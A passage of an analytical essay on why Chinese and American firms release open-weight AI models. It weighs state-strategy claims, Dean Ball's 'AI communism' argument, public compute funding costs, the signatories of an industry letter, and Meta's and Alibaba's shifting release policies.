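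Dean Ball gave a similar explanation in his post about K3, which onusoz (2026) reproduced in full. He thought the companies published their models partly out of conviction and partly because they were behind and knew that few people would pay for a second-best model from China. Lambert, who has visited several of the labs, thinks they wanted users, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. In Interconnects he writes that their core aim, much like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, is to build the best model they can.

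Publishing model weights also helps Chinese developers make up for their shortage of computing power to serve customers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power, according to Cheung and Wang.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party call open-weight releases "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence" and say that its money-making stage has begun. As evidence, they cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with products that are hard to switch away from. Cheung and Wang found a similar idea in an article by the law professor Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too.

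These documents show that some officials and scholars welcome dependence on Chinese models, but they are much weaker evidence that the state planned the releases. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba's managers argued over whether to publish, which would be odd if Beijing had already decided. Lambert knew of no senior Chinese leader who had spoken publicly about open-source AI before Xi Jinping did so in July 2026, long after R1. But official support for open source in general is older, and Luong leaves open whether China's approach reflects "genuine strategic preference or adaptation to necessity".

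The committees' best evidence for a second stage is the stricter licences, but a start-up preparing to sell shares would have reason to tighten its terms even if the state didn't tell it to. The plan would also be hard to complete. Stout points out that a company that sells below cost to drive out rivals needs a way to raise prices later, and that this is hard to imagine for a developer that has given its weights away. K3's licence shows that a developer can still charge for its next model, but customers can keep the old one or switch, as DoorDash said it could for most uses.

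The practical explanation fits the record better, but it doesn't remove the committees' concern, because Beijing could still take advantage of a dependence it had done little to create. CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, argues that widespread use of Chinese models would give the Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

### "Full AI communism"

Ball foresaw "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI, and called it a "dystopian hellscape". He also said that while he was in government, many self-described accelerationists lobbied him for a federally funded data centre with an "eleven or twelve-figure" budget (at least $10 billion). Start-ups would have trained models there at a subsidy and then given them away.

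Ball didn't spell out the argument, but it seems to extend his claim about investment. If free models drive private investors away and people still want better models, only the state is left to fund them. The weak step is assuming that a developer can recover its costs only by selling access.

Stout replies that "a commodity is not communism". His main example is Linux, the free operating system on which most cloud computing runs. Many companies that depend on Linux pay engineers to improve it because each of them benefits from the result. Android, which is built on Linux, is somewhat different. Google pays for most of its development and gives it away because phones bring people to Google's search engine and app store. Nvidia and Alibaba are in much the same position, with chips and cloud services in place of search. *Open-source communism*, the reply to Ball that compared weights to programming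 languages, says Ball is applying economic intuitions to a field that has historically behaved differently from ordinary markets.

The usual objection to these precedents is that training a model costs far more than writing software did. The timing of the cost also matters. Thousands of people can improve Linux a little at a time, and code written ten years ago may still be useful. A training run is one very large purchase that the developer has to make before anyone knows how good the model will be, and the model is out of date within a year. A group of companies could share the bill, but each would be tempted to let the others pay. Linux shows that free software doesn't need state funding, but it is a poor guide to whether near-frontier models do. Android is the better precedent, because one rich company can pay for a whole training run.

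China does not fit Ball's argument well. Its officials describe AI as a public good, but its best-known open models come from companies that so far seem to rely more on investors than on the state. Private investors value these companies at tens of billions of dollars, and the companies are selling shares to raise more money.

### Proposals for public money

Ball was right that many supporters of open models want government help. The ATOM Project wants the United States to have several laboratories training open models, each with at least 10,000 leading chips. It doesn't insist that the government pay for all of them. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) presents James Landay's argument that universities should build open models. He says they can plan beyond the next product and publish the training data and code that companies keep back. He calls open weights without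 these only "open distribution". Stanford already trains open models, so it could expect to receive some of any new funding.

Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, have asked for something similar in response to Chinese state support. On the day they published their report on Chinese models, they urged the Trump administration to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to have agencies buy those developers' products (The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*).

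The sums involved need not be anything like the ones Ball heard about. At an assumed $2 an hour for each chip, renting 10,000 chips for a year costs about $175 million, before staff and data. A $10 billion data centre would pay for 57 years of that. If each chip managed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a three-month training run would perform

10<sup>4</sup> × (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × (7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds) ≈ 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

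That is twice the figure Luong gives for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the largest Chinese models of 2025. But xAI's Grok 4, from the same year, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the same cluster would need four years to perform that many. A country could therefore use an ordinary research budget to pay for good open models that are some way behind the leaders. If it wanted public models at the frontier, or if private developers stopped advancing the frontier, the cost would rise towards the range that alarmed Ball.

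Even then, "communism" would be the wrong word for most of what people propose, since governments pay for weather forecasts and basic research without owning the companies that use them. Lambert agreed with Ball about investment but thought this part of the post was mistaken and that using the word without explanation caused much of the anger. Ball's underlying worry is more reasonable. If the state became the only organisation that could afford to train capable models, it would have great power over what they could do, even if anyone could download them.

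### Who signed the industry letter

A week after Ball's post, a coalition led by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter asks Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. It also defends distillation as a common technique, as distinct from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". More than 200 organisations eventually signed, and most of them would gain from what it asks for:

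| What the signatory sells | Examples | What it gains from open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | Every copy of a model needs chips |
| Cloud computing and hosting | Amazon, CoreWeave, Together AI | Customers rent machines to run the models |
| Products that use AI | DoorDash, Notion, Zoom | Lower costs and a choice of suppliers |
| Open models | Mistral, Reflection | Freedom to publish, and perhaps subsidised computing |
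| Mainly closed models | OpenAI, Google | Less obvious |

Lambert's Interconnects also signed the letter. The letter does not show that the signatories will pay for open models. It commits none of them to publish anything, and most of them benefit most when somebody else does the training. Fast Company Middle East names two signatories, Amazon and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, among the investors making large bets on closed laboratories. These interests do not make the letter wrong, and competition that helps DoorDash may also help its customers.

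OpenAI has more to lose from free competitors than almost anyone else on the list. But signing had little downside for OpenAI because it already publishes some smaller models, and refusing would have looked bad so soon after Ball's post.

Anthropic, which does not release its models' weights, did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never sought a ban on open weights. He wanted to keep the most powerful chips out of China and to punish foreign developers who train on large numbers of Western models' answers. Both measures would hurt Anthropic's cheapest competitors, but someone who sincerely feared dangerous models might also propose them, so we can't tell from the proposals which motive is stronger. Statements that go against a speaker's interest are more useful. The letter admits that developers can't control weights once they are released,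 and Amodei did not ask for the ban that would have helped his company most.

### Whether the money will last

Meta shows how quickly a sponsor can change its policy. It was the main American champion of open models until it moved its best work to a closed line called Muse Spark. In late July, Mark Zuckerberg argued in the Wall Street Journal for distributing powerful models widely. Two weeks later, Meta published Muse Glimmer under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and can run on a PC with a single consumer graphics card. K3 is more than 90 times as large. Meta also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which would be much stronger evidence of its commitment to open models than Glimmer.

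Alibaba moved the other way, from closed to open, with Qwen 3.8. Its cloud business benefits when people use its models, and Meta has no comparable business renting computing power to the public. That may explain part of the difference, although Alibaba had the same cloud business when it kept Qwen 3 Max closed. Competition from Kimi probably mattered too, since a closed Alibaba model would have had trouble attracting developers who could download Kimi's K3.

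Funding from chip and cloud companies looks the most durable, because they gain even if nobody pays for the model. But they don't necessarily need the model to be near the frontier. Small, useful models also increase chip sales, and most of the models that American companies gave away in 2025 were small.

Developers whose main product is the model, such as Moonshot and MiniMax, are more likely to tighten their terms. They could extend fees to more hosts, publish later, or keep their best model closed and release the one before it. If Li and Ball are right that Chinese developers publish largely because customers won't pay for a second-best closed model, a developer that caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic would have less reason to publish. But foreign customers' distrust of a service run from China might still lead it to keep its weights open for longer than one would expect from its finances.
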